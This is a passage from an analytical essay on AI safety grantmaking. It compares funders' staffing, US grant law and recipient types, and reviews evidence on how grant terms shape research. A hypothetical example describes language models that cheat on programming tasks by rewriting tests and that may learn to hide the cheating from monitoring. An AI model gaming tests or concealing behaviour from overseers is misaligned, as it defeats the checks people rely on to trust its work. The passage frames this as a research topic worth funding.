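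LTFF comes last partly because it made far fewer grants in 2025 than in earlier years. In the year to March 2023, it distributed about $6 million per full-time-equivalent employee, slightly more than Coefficient Giving did in 2025, even though LTFF's grants were very small. The comparison favors LTFF because its figure excludes the staff who handled contracts and payments.

The amount each funder moves per staff member depends on which staff are counted. Only 43 of Coefficient Giving's 75 staff work on its AI grantmaking teams, and counting only them raises its figure to $9.5 million per person. Manifund assigns 18 of Longview's staff to AI safety, but Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts the number of AI grantmakers at six going into 2026. With six, Longview moved $10 million per person, three times the figure in the table.

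SFF's ratio is too high because it counts only staff, who do not choose the grants. A past Recommender described the job as a month or two of work. Twelve people working for two months each would add two full-time years and lower SFF's figure to $2.9 million. That figure still leaves out the roughly 40 volunteer Speculators. SFF also saves time after making a grant, because it generally does not track what recipients do with the money.

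Relying on part-time evaluators also has drawbacks. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 Recommenders called the process slow and a bad experience for both applicants and evaluators. The Recommender thought SFF's decisions probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers say they are short-staffed. When the organization was hiring in May 2026, one of them wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If it hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. A former colleague estimated in March 2026, without much confidence, that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. This person had regularly seen promising proposals rejected or delayed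 because nobody had time to examine them.

Paying for more staff has not solved the shortage. The technical safety team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people prefer to stay in research. One grantmaker was told, when offered the job, that no other candidate was left. The team could accept weaker candidates, but it worries about the long-term effects of lowering its standards much. The shortage is therefore partly the result of the team's choice to make fewer grants rather than accept worse judgment.

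Some outsiders doubt that staff time is the real obstacle. The past Recommender replied to the May announcement by naming five organizations, including METR and MATS, that could make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this approach works, and SFF may be doing harm if it doesn't.

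The grantmaker said a good organization might still lack money because it wants other donors, its extra spending falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, it has grown since its last grant, or it is waiting for a review. Only the last two reasons are clearly about staff time. The grantmaker also expected the new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and creating new organizations, which usually takes much longer than answering applications.

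To help create an organization, a funder's staff must identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the founder start. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which looks for such founders, offers at least $200,000 even at its earliest stage. This work can change the type of recipient. Jason Gross asked Coefficient Giving for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. A grantmaker encouraged Gross to plan something bigger and, after several conversations, gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. With less staff time, Gross's request would probably have led only to a small grant for one experiment.

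Coefficient Giving thus spends scarce staff time on funding founders, which takes more of that time per dollar. A belief that the field lacks certain organizations explains this better than a wish to save time. A funder that chose organizations only to save time would do little besides renew its largest grants.

Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, disagrees that evaluators' hours are the main limit on spending billions of dollars well. Parikh thinks the field more urgently needs to get better at noticing and acting on important considerations that others underrate. Full-time grantmaking leaves little time to develop such insights, so hiring more full-time evaluators might not help much. But Parikh also wrote that dedicated staff greatly help with the small grants that were LTFF's specialty. These views are compatible if insight is the main limit on spending large sums well, but staff time is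 the main limit on small grants.

Expertise may matter more than either side's argument about hours suggests. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without one colleague who knew those areas well. A critic who had spoken with the organization three times concluded that it could fund more theoretical alignment work, but that most of its grantmakers couldn't judge such work. Many of the people this critic would have chosen as grantmakers didn't want to give up research but were interested in regranting part-time, which would still use their judgment.

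### What US law requires

A US charity may pay individuals if the payments serve its charitable purpose. The lightest of the rules on paying individuals is *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956), an IRS tax ruling that requires charities to record who received the money, how much and why, how they chose the person, and whether that person has ties to the charity's officers or major donors.

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, face stricter ones. If a foundation pays an individual for travel, study or similar purposes, it owes an excise tax unless the grant meets the conditions in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*:

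- The foundation must select recipients objectively, from a large enough group, using a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance.
- The people making the selection must not be in a position to benefit from it.
- The grant must be a scholarship, a qualifying prize, or money for a specific purpose such as producing a report or improving a research skill.

An ordinary grant for independent research could meet the last condition. Funders need to take more care with the rule about private benefit, because evaluators and applicants in this field often work together.

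Getting approval is mostly one-time work, because the IRS approves the foundation's procedure rather than each grant. If the IRS doesn't object within 45 days, the foundation may treat the procedure as approved until it hears otherwise. After that, the foundation must collect reports from recipients and investigate if a grant seems to be going wrong. A foundation that makes 200 such grants can spread the setup work across them, but one that makes two might reasonably not bother.

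A foundation can also avoid these rules by paying an organization that picks the individuals. The organization must choose completely independently, and the foundation can't earmark the money for a named person. Coefficient Giving's grant to BlueDot and its regranting through FAR.AI broadly work this way. This also saves staff time, but the funder gives up choosing the recipients, which may be what it cares about most.

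Companies are harder to fund than charities. A private foundation can give to a public charity, a category that includes most private universities, without special supervision, and the IRS treats government bodies similarly. To fund a company, it must take "expenditure responsibility", which the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* breaks into steps. The foundation investigates the company's history and managers, then gets a signed promise to spend the money only on the agreed purpose and repay anything misspent. It also collects annual reports and reports the grant to the IRS. Missing one step can make the whole grant taxable. In one case, a foundation left a grant off its annual return and had to treat it as taxable even after filing a corrected return.

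The depth of the initial inquiry can vary with the size of the grant, but even a $20,000 grant still requires the agreement and the reports. Loans and charitable investments count as grants for this purpose. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures normally donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in companies affected by the policy work they fund.

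A foundation that funds a foreign organization can avoid the tax in three ways, according to the IRS. The tax doesn't apply if the IRS already recognizes the organization as a public charity. If it doesn't, a qualified lawyer, accountant or tax agent can certify that the organization is equivalent to one, and the foundation can generally rely on that advice for two tax periods. Otherwise, the foundation must take expenditure responsibility. Each option is routine for a multimillion-dollar grant to an established institute but burdensome for a small grant to a new group abroad.

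The strictest rule applies to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a sponsoring charity owns and controls while the donor advises on where the money goes (Council on Foundations, *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*). The U.S. Code (2023) taxes any payment from such a fund to a "natural person", whatever its purpose and even if the recipient was chosen through an approved selection procedure.

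### SFF's sponsor rule and LTFF's legal risks

SFF requires individuals to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. It does not say why, but a likely reason is that its charity grants can involve checks by a donor-advised fund, and such funds are banned from paying individuals. A reader commenting on *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until ...*, about the first round in 2019, already understood that SFF focused on nonprofits largely because sending money to individuals was much more complicated. According to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* entry, SFF's leaders also ran a sister organization, Survival and Flourishing Projects, which made smaller grants to individuals. They evidently set it up because they wanted to fund some individuals.

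The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that it "doesn't target a specific type of organization" and that the results depend on its Recommenders. It pays companies through Survival and Flourishing Corp, the business that runs its process, after background checks that can take one to three months. By default, recipients must release what they produce under open licenses, which probably discourages some companies.

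The sponsor rule costs individuals money and takes up their time. The sponsor Ashgro hires the project's leader as an employee and charges fees that typically start at 5%, or $2,000 on a $40,000 grant. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* offers an alternative. But applicants must find a sponsor before they know whether SFF will give them anything. A well-connected researcher can probably do that quickly, but a newcomer may not know where to start.

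LTFF could legally pay individuals directly because it belonged to a charity that was able to do so. But according to Parikh's account when the fund closed, some of the grants Parikh favored were legally awkward, including some to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. These grants could also harm the reputation of LTFF's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and many took a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh gradually became less willing to consider them. LTFF's rejection figures would not include grants it never seriously considered.

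Parikh thought the charity's caution was reasonable but did not want to keep working under it. The problem may be fixable, since these grants are still within the scope of the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) and EA Funds is working on better procedures for them.

Lawyers are less help with reputational risk. In 2026 Survival and Flourishing Corp declined to process some grants that SFF's evaluators had recommended. It does not want to fund work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That October, SFF also withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found contrary to its values. A grant to an individual ties the funder more closely to that person than a grant to their employer would, because an organization can distance itself from one employee's remarks.

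### Which constraints a funder could remove

A funder that makes many grants can remove most of the legal constraints at little expense. A foundation can get its selection procedure approved once, and a donor using a donor-advised fund can pay through sponsors for a fee of around 5%. Grants to companies and foreign groups require more paperwork, which matters mainly when the grants are small. These expenses would be small relative to Coefficient Giving's budget of about $1 billion. The same rules did limit LTFF, a smaller fund with part-time managers and a cautious host.

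Staff time is a tighter constraint, at least for grants that need expert judgment, because funders can hire more staff more easily than they can find people who understand a research field well. A funder can still delegate small grants to an organization like BlueDot, or give budgets to researchers who want to evaluate grants part-time. Coefficient Giving has delegated small grants to BlueDot, which suggests that it saw some value in them but thought they were a poor use of its own staff's time.

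These constraints explain why large funders seldom pay individuals directly, but not why Coefficient Giving favored universities while SFF favored small nonprofits. The law treats a ten-person charity and a large university much the same, and a $500,000 grant to one need not take longer to review than a grant of the same size to the other. LTFF's choices are even harder to explain this way, because it specialized in recipients who took the most staff time per dollar and created legal trouble. The funders' own judgment must have mattered in these choices.

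Lightcone Commons may soon provide a better test. Tallinn and Moskovitz, who finance SFF's main round, also donate to it, and some of the same people evaluate applications for both. Unlike SFF, it accepts individuals without charity status or a sponsor. It expected its first round to distribute about $45 million but had published no list of grants by November 1, 2026. If individuals receive a much larger share there than the 2% they received from SFF in 2025, SFF's sponsor rule has probably been keeping them out.

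## How a researcher's position and funding terms affect the choice of problem

Recipient type matters most if the same question leads to different research depending on who gets the money. At least seven conditions could cause this, even when funders agree about AI risk. The table compares these conditions in three typical settings.

| Condition | Individual on a six-month stipend | University laboratory | Small nonprofit with general support |
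|---|---|---|---|
| Length of funding | Six months | Several years, often enough for a doctorate | A year or two, plus any reserves |
| Need for publications | Low, though a paper helps with renewal | High, since students and young professors need them for their careers | Moderate, since a tool or private report may count as much |
| Supervision | Little, unless a mentor volunteers | A professor, who also influences the subject | A director and colleagues |
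| Team size | One | A professor and several students | A handful of staff |
| Computing power and models | Public models and whatever the grant covers | A shared cluster | Its own budget and sometimes special access to a company's models |
| Freedom to change direction | High from day to day, but the grant is for a stated project | Limited by thesis topics | High for the director, lower for the staff |
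| Next funder to please | A small fund, within months | Government panels as well as philanthropists | One or two large donors, often every year |

### One question in three settings

Suppose Nadia studies language models that cheat on programming tasks, for instance by rewriting a test so that a broken program passes. She suspects that training a model not to cheat may only teach it to hide the cheating. Three funders agree that the problem is important, and each would support her in a different setting.

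Nadia has a six-month stipend of $50,000 and has to apply for her next grant in about the fourth month, so she needs something to show by then. She picks a small public model that she can train cheaply and looks for one convincing case of hidden cheating. She is free to try an odd idea, but no one warns her that another group gave up on the same approach last year. If she finds a case, she will have shown that the problem can occur, but not that it occurs in the large models people use.

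As a doctoral student, Nadia has about five years. Conference reviewers will expect comparisons with earlier methods, so she asks which of five training methods best reduces hidden cheating on a standard set of tasks. She can spend a year building the tasks carefully. Her supervisor, an expert on software testing, steers her toward that side of the problem. If the first year goes badly, she will probably narrow the question and keep going, because she still needs a thesis.

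Nadia works with two engineers at a nonprofit with eight staff. An AI company gives them early access to a new model and wants to know whether the company's monitoring would catch a model that hides its cheating. They test that, and may never publish the results. If the experiments look hopeless after a month, the director can move all three to another project without asking a donor. But the director has eight salaries to pay, and prefers projects that next year's evaluators will easily understand.

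Nadia's question has led to three different studies, even though the funders share the same beliefs. Some of the differences come from the grant terms. With a three-year stipend, Nadia would not need a quick result, while a nonprofit on a six-month project grant would need one as much as she did. A larger stipend could also pay for more computing power. The thesis, the supervisor's expertise and the company's trust come with the position, and a funder can't easily add them to a stipend.

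A fair test of how recipient type affects the choice of problem would compare people in different positions who had the same amount of money, for the same time, with the same freedom. Studies of science funding rarely come close to this, because most follow university researchers, whose grants vary in length and size but who are all the same type of recipient.

### Longer grants and riskier research

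The best-known evidence that funding terms affect research comes from biology and medicine. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared leading scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, with peers on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. HHMI's grants were larger, lasted longer and came with fewer constraints. Its scientists produced more papers that were highly cited and more that were rarely cited, as one would expect if they took more risks. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

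The effect of funding terms may be large. According to an essay quoted on the blog Nintil, grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) made scientists 96% more likely to produce breakthrough work. But Nintil notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite, and HHMI may simply be good at spotting people about to do their best work. Even if the grants caused the difference, their length, their size and the freedom they gave all varied together, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

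Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used an experiment to separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size. They offered 4,175 professors at major US universities a hypothetical grant, with a random length of 2 to 10 years and a random value of $100,000 to $2 million. Each professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow.

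Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects. Doubling a grant's length raised the share who chose riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a researcher's position, because both groups received the same random mix of offers. However, tenure was not randomly assigned, and tenured professors also tend to have more reputation and resources to risk.

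Longer grants also made professors, tenured or not, care less about speed. Extending a grant from 2 years to 10 lowered the share who wanted to work faster by about nine percentage points, compared with an average of 36%. But funders rarely change their grants that much, and a more realistic change of 15–30% in length or size moved the professors' choices by only one or two points. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last a year longer.

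Only 3% of the professors whom Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey, although those who did resembled the others in funding and publications. Professors may also act differently with a real grant than they predict they would with a hypothetical one.

The results are least informative about people like Nadia. The shortest grant in the experiment was four times as long as her stipend, and the professors got only about 16% of their pay from grants and similar temporary money, so most of their salary continues when a grant ends. Nadia would lose her whole income when her stipend ends, so an extra year of funding would probably affect her choices more than theirs.

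### What happens to risky work at renewal

A researcher who expects to apply again has a reason to choose work that the next panel will like. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's main type of research grant from 1980 to 2015 and measured risk in four ways, using the papers that each grant produced. The table shows how much less often the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants than the safest tenth.

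| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|
| Results at the extremes, either hits or failures | 9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| Disruptiveness, meaning that later work builds on the new papers and not on their sources | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| Distance from the researcher's own earlier work | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Distance from what others in the field study | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

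The third row is the most relevant to the choice of problem, since it suggests that grantees who change direction are less likely to get more money. The penalty for risk was larger for inexperienced researchers and in newer research areas. The NIH renewed grants for novel work more often than other grants, so novelty itself was not penalized.

The study is observational, and a panel that refuses to renew a failed project may be making a sensible decision. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty may be justified but suspect that it is too large, partly because patents cited papers from the riskier grants more often when the NIH renewed those grants. They could study only projects that had already won one grant, so the penalty for risky first applications may be larger.

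Researchers seem to adjust their plans to suit funders. In a 2021 survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a program known for quick decisions, said they would change their research significantly if they didn't have to meet funding agencies' demands.

Frequent applications also take time, but this may be a smaller problem than it seems. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, used survey data on how scientists spend their time and found that those who did more fundraising did not do significantly less research. Writing a proposal can also help researchers plan a project. Even if renewals waste little time, they could still lead people to choose safer problems.

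### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder could also pay researchers in any position to work on the problems it cares about. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' responses to NIH calls for research on particular topics to estimate how much this costs. It covers 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2–3 million each.

Persuading a scientist to move by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of topic, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures, which imply an ordinary grant of about $330,000 a year, come from an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

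Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how similar the call's subject was to their earlier work than on money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

The cost estimate depends on a model of how scientists decide whether to compete and on a measure of how far apart two topics are. The calls also attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may have outweighed their extra cost.

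For most funders, finding people who already want to work on a problem is probably cheaper than persuading others to take it up. If funders choose recipients this way, a difference in subject between their grants to universities and to individuals may mostly reflect what the recipients were already doing. The grants would then have changed how much of each kind of research gets done, but not anyone's choice of problem.

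### Do small teams do more original work?

Individuals and small nonprofits usually work in smaller teams than large institutes do. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 and found that small teams more often opened new directions, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. In an earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they traced part of the difference to topic and research design, so team size may affect both which problems people choose and how they work on them.

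Their main measure, the disruption index, sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the new paper but none of its sources (F), some cite both the paper and at least one source (B), and some cite only the sources (R). The score is

(F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the sources. The score is (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.2. If the new paper had a longer list of sources, and 320 papers cited only those, the score would fall to 40 / 400 = 0.1, even though the paper's ideas were exactly the same.

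Reference lists have grown much longer. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) report that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams also grew over this period, so large teams might have lower disruption scores only because their papers are more recent. Petersen and colleagues analyzed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found that team size had a tiny effect, which became positive for teams of eight or more.

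Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years, which is too short because small teams' papers take longer to gain recognition. Using the same statistical model, Lin and colleagues also found that larger teams scored higher after five years, but small teams scored higher after ten years or more.

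In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), Leibel and Bornmann tested how much the result for team size depends on choices like these. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in medicine and the natural sciences. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 versions and significantly less disruptive in 38. They then kept the 60 versions they considered defensible, all of which counted citations for at least ten years and compared each author's papers with one another. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 58 of these and significantly less disruptive in none.

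But the difference was very small, averaging about 5% of a standard deviation between a team of two and a team of seven. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruptiveness was about 30% of a standard deviation. So if the index measures originality at all, a funder who wants original work should care much more about who is on the team than about its size.

This weakens the advice Evans drew from the original study. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans urged funders to behave like venture capitalists and support many small, largely separate efforts. There may still be good reasons to do so that don't depend on the disruption index. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers.

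### Grant size and output per dollar

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, asked whether a funder gets more from a few large grants or many small ones. They studied 374 university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology, all with grants from Canada's main science funding agency. For each researcher, they compared four years of funding with four measures of output, including the number of papers and of highly cited papers.

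They assumed that output grows in proportion to funding raised to a power, b. If b is below 1, doubling a grant produces less than twice the output. For the number of papers in animal biology, b was 0.40, so a researcher with twice the money published about 32% more. In chemistry it was 0.84, which gives 79% more. A few estimates for chemistry were slightly above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers.

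Two researchers with small grants tended to produce more than one researcher with a grant twice the size, including 20% more highly cited papers. The best paper from the researcher with the larger grant received 14% fewer citations, on average, than the best paper from either of two researchers who each had half as much. Funding two researchers gives the funder two chances of supporting someone exceptional.

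Fortin and Currie could not see all of the researchers' other funding, did not randomize grants, and did not measure books, patents or the training of students. Still, if a lack of money had been holding researchers back, those whose grants increased should have gone on to produce noticeably more, and they did not.

This study measures how much researchers produced, not what they chose to study. Myers and Tham provide some evidence on that choice. Raising a hypothetical grant from $100,000 to $2 million increased the share of professors who would expand ongoing projects by about eight percentage points. It reduced the share who would try new directions by about five points, although this decrease could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons they made. If the decrease is real, a funder that makes small grants may get somewhat more exploration from any type of recipient.

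### Applying the evidence to AI safety

The evidence on renewals probably applies to AI safety, where many applicants are new to research and work in new areas. They also have few funders to turn to, since Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money. But some AI safety funders reward different things than the NIH does. SFF and LTFF have both favored projects that greatly excite at least one evaluator, which gives people who want another grant from such funders a reason to propose work that is bold or sounds bold.

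Changing topics is probably easier for many safety researchers than for the scientists in Myers's study. A recent graduate has no laboratory to refit and no long record in one specialty. Switching is harder for an established professor who enters the field from elsewhere. Myers's results suggest that even Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research drew mostly people whose work already resembled its topics.

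Fortin and Currie's case for small grants applies less well to research that needs a lot of computing power. If an experiment on a large model costs $300,000, three people with $100,000 each can't run it separately. They can still write theory papers or study small models, so a funder that makes only small grants will tend to get that kind of work. This effect comes from grant size and would disappear if each person received $300,000. There were hints of a minimum useful grant in the Canadian data too, but it was only about 16,000 to 25,000 Canadian dollars a year, and universities paid the researchers' own salaries. Access to a company's unreleased models depends more on the recipient's position than on grant size, because a company may trust an organization it already works with more than a stranger on a stipend.

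Citation data are also little help in judging recent AI safety research. If a reliable disruption score takes ten years, nobody can properly score a 2026 paper until 2036. Much of the field's work appears in forum posts or private reports, which citation databases mostly miss.

The evidence on team size may go out of date first, because AI systems now do a growing share of research. In the papers that Wu and colleagues studied, a team of one was a person working alone, but Nadia could now have AI agents write her code, run her experiments and check whether anyone has tried the idea before. She might then finish in six months the careful comparison that would once have taken her years as a doctoral student, if her grant also covered the computing costs. She would still lack the nonprofit's access to unreleased models. She might also need a supervisor more than before, since agents can produce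 results faster than one person can check them.

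## Do beliefs or recipient types explain the differences between portfolios?

No funder has assigned AI safety grants at random to different types of recipient, so nobody has cleanly tested whether recipient type changes the research. Grant records allow some rough tests. In SFF's 2025 round, separate groups of evaluators directed the same donor's money. In 2023, two programs gave away that donor's money at the same time, to similar applicants. SFF and Open Philanthropy also shared some grantees. All three funders had to decide how much to support theoretical alignment research, which a professor, an independent researcher or a small nonprofit can do.

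### One donor, three groups of evaluators

Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has divided its Recommenders into three tracks, with six in the Main track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness tracks. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) calls a society free when people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power, and fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine their chances in life. SFF thinks a search for bipartisan consensus can neglect such values, so it picks some Recommenders who specifically hold them. Applicants can flag their application for one of these tracks, but any Recommender may fund any eligible application. The tracks therefore share the same donor and legal rules, and nearly the same applicants.

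In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $46,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main track and $1.561 million from its Freedom track. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, got $12,000 from Main and $1.002 million from Freedom. Across the fund's whole list, only 32% of the two tracks' money would have gone to the same recipients if their budgets had been equal, compared with 11% in 2024.

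| Recipient | Main, 2024 | Freedom, 2024 | Main, 2025 | Freedom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $0 | $54,000 | $46,000 | $1,561,000 |
| PIBBSS | – | – | $12,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Topos Institute | $0 | $213,000 | $7,000 | $211,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $439,000 | $28,000 | $1,245,000 | $26,000 |
| MATS | $639,000 | $0 | $289,000 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project | $71,000 | $352,000 | $1,530,000 | $361,000 |
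| Timaeus | $343,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $195,000 |

These gaps probably overstate how much the Recommenders disagreed, because the software takes account of what an organization has already received. Suppose a Main Recommender values an organization's first dollar at 8 and a Freedom Recommender values it at 9. For both, the value falls by one point with every $500,000 the organization receives, and both have other uses for the money worth 7.5. Alone, the Main Recommender would give $250,000 and the Freedom Recommender $750,000. Together, they take turns until the organization has $250,000, half from each. The Main Recommender then stops, and the Freedom Recommender adds another $500,000. The published list would show $625,000 from Freedom and $125,000 from Main, a ratio of five to one instead of three to one. If the Main Recommender had spent the early turns on higher-valued grants, the list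 might show nothing from Main.

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated spending another $15 million, MIRI got only $160,000, and PIBBSS got too little to appear on the list. The Main Recommenders may have disliked both organizations or thought that both already had enough money.

Conflicts of interest may also have lowered MIRI's figure, since two of the six Main Recommenders lead MIRI and may have had to recuse themselves. But the Main track also gave MIRI nothing in 2024, when neither of them was among the Recommenders who agreed to be named. Their roles at MIRI are also unlikely to explain PIBBSS's $12,000. Matching pledges, which made up most of both recommendations, raised an applicant's value to every Recommender, so they don't explain the gap between tracks.

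The Main and Freedom tracks seem to have had lasting preferences across 2024 and 2025. Thirty-three organizations got money from the Main or Freedom track in both years. For 24 of them, the same track gave the larger share of its own budget each year, compared with about 17 expected by chance. Two of the three Freedom Recommenders served in both years, while the named Main Recommenders had all changed. Some of the pattern could come from applicants flagging the same track each year, but at least $2.2 million of the Freedom track's 2025 money went to applications that had not flagged freedom.

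Lasting preferences don't fully explain the differences between portfolios. The Freedom track gave MIRI almost thirty times as much in 2025 as in 2024, with mostly the same Recommenders. MIRI may have asked for more, and the Freedom Recommenders certainly had more to give. They directed 17% of the round in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and 41% in 2025, more than three times the top of SFF's estimate. If each track had kept its 2024 share of the money, and every grant had changed in proportion, MIRI would have received about $730,000 instead of $1.6 million. Tallinn's choice of which Recommenders to trust with the money therefore mattered about as much to MIRI as the Recommenders' opinion of MIRI.

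### Evaluators who preferred universities

Both the Main and Freedom tracks mostly funded small nonprofits, so comparing them shows little about recipient type. The Fairness track is a more useful comparison because in 2024 it gave half of its $2.26 million to universities, including Brown, Cambridge and the University of California, Berkeley. The Main track gave universities $4,000 out of $11.78 million that year, and the Freedom track gave them nothing. In 2025, 19% of the Fairness money went directly to universities, compared with 0.3% in each of the other tracks.

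Legal rules and the donor's identity can't explain this difference, because they were the same for all three tracks. The applicants differed slightly, though. Nine recipients on the 2024 list had no Speculation Grant, the usual way into the round, and none of them got money from the Main or Freedom tracks. The Fairness Recommenders probably brought most of them in, perhaps because they knew more academics or because most work on fairness in AI happens at universities. Either way, choosing evaluators with different values changed the type of recipient.

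The individuals and universities on the 2025 list also worked on different subjects. The three individuals, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, all do theoretical research on alignment. The three universities received money for Cornell's Responsible AI Lab, Oxford's AI governance group and a Toronto group working on language processing for AI safety. This difference isn't evidence that being at a university leads people away from theory, because different evaluators chose the two groups, and probably chose them for the work they already did. The Fairness Recommenders supplied 59% of the money for the three universities and none for the three individuals.

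Universities with different funders also worked on different problems. Open Philanthropy's university grants in 2025 included one to Maryland for studying hidden meanings in language models' written reasoning, which differs greatly from the work of a responsible AI lab. If being at a university largely determined what researchers study, the two funders' university grants should be more alike.

### Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money in other hands

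In the second half of 2023, Tallinn was the largest donor both to SFF's round and to Lightspeed Grants, a separate program with its own evaluators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the two had similar applicant pools. The table compares Lightspeed's grants with Tallinn's charitable grants through SFF.

| | Lightspeed Grants | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Total from Tallinn | $9.62 million | $7.10 million |
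| Recipients | 95 | 33 |
| Median amount | $55,000 | $96,000 |
| Recipients listed under a person's name | 50 | 0 |
| Share of money for those recipients | 40% | 0% |

Some of the 50 entries under a person's name were for organizations or larger projects, such as a $404,200 litigation effort. Leaving out the four clearest cases lowers the share of money going to named people from 40% to 30%. That is still very different from SFF's share, even though the money came from the same person in the same months.

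SFF's requirement that individuals find a sponsor is a more likely reason for their absence from its 2023 grants than Lightspeed's earlier funding. SFF's evaluators knew what Lightspeed had decided, and SFF used Lightspeed's amounts as inputs to its own round so that the two programs would not give anyone too much. Individuals who already had Lightspeed money would have needed less from SFF. But ten organizations, including FAR.AI and Palisade Research, got money from both. SFF's 2024 list still includes no one under their own name except for a research program led by Sam Eisenstat, and individuals received only 2% of the money in 2025. Another possible explanation for the difference between the portfolios is that Lightspeed's evaluators liked funding individuals.

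The individuals on Lightspeed's list worked on very different subjects. At least seven of the 50 entries were for interpretability, which usually means experiments on real models. Others were for the theory of agents, a podcast, campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, and vegan nutrition. Payor received $266,000 for alignment research. Working alone evidently didn't push people toward one kind of research, so the choice of three theorists as the only individuals on SFF's 2025 list reflects that year's evaluators more than the type of recipient.

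Tallinn also funded individuals through LTFF. In the 2023 round, SFF recommended $564,000 of Tallinn's money for LTFF, and Lightspeed added $197,659. In 2024 SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, another grantmaking fund, along with $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $90,000 for Manifund. Together they made up 6% of that round. Tallinn seems to have been willing to fund individuals as long as someone else found and paid them.

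Moskovitz's giving follows a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy, which he largely financed, made no grants to independent researchers in the sample from early 2025. Yet it supplied about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. If that share held for all LTFF payouts from January 2022 to April 2023, about $5.5 million of Open Philanthropy's money went out in grants averaging $37,000. In 2026 Moskovitz also began giving through SFF, whose evaluators had until then favored small nonprofits. A donor with one set of beliefs can thus end up supporting all the main types of recipient by using several groups of evaluators.

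The first grants from Lightcone Commons will be hard to interpret, because donors there also choose which evaluators to follow and how closely. If individuals receive a large share of Tallinn's money, the reason could be the lack of a sponsor rule or a different set of evaluators. Comparing grants that the same evaluators recommended in both places would help show which.

### Grantees that SFF and Open Philanthropy shared

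If SFF and Open Philanthropy had very different beliefs, we would expect them to share few recipients. At least six of SFF's 88 recipients in 2025 also got money from Open Philanthropy at around the same time: FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford AI governance group, PIBBSS, MATS and SecureBio. SFF recommended $4.04 million for them, or 12% of its total. If Open Philanthropy was also supporting RAND and the evaluation group METR, for which SFF recommended $1.02 million and $548,000, the share would rise to 16%.

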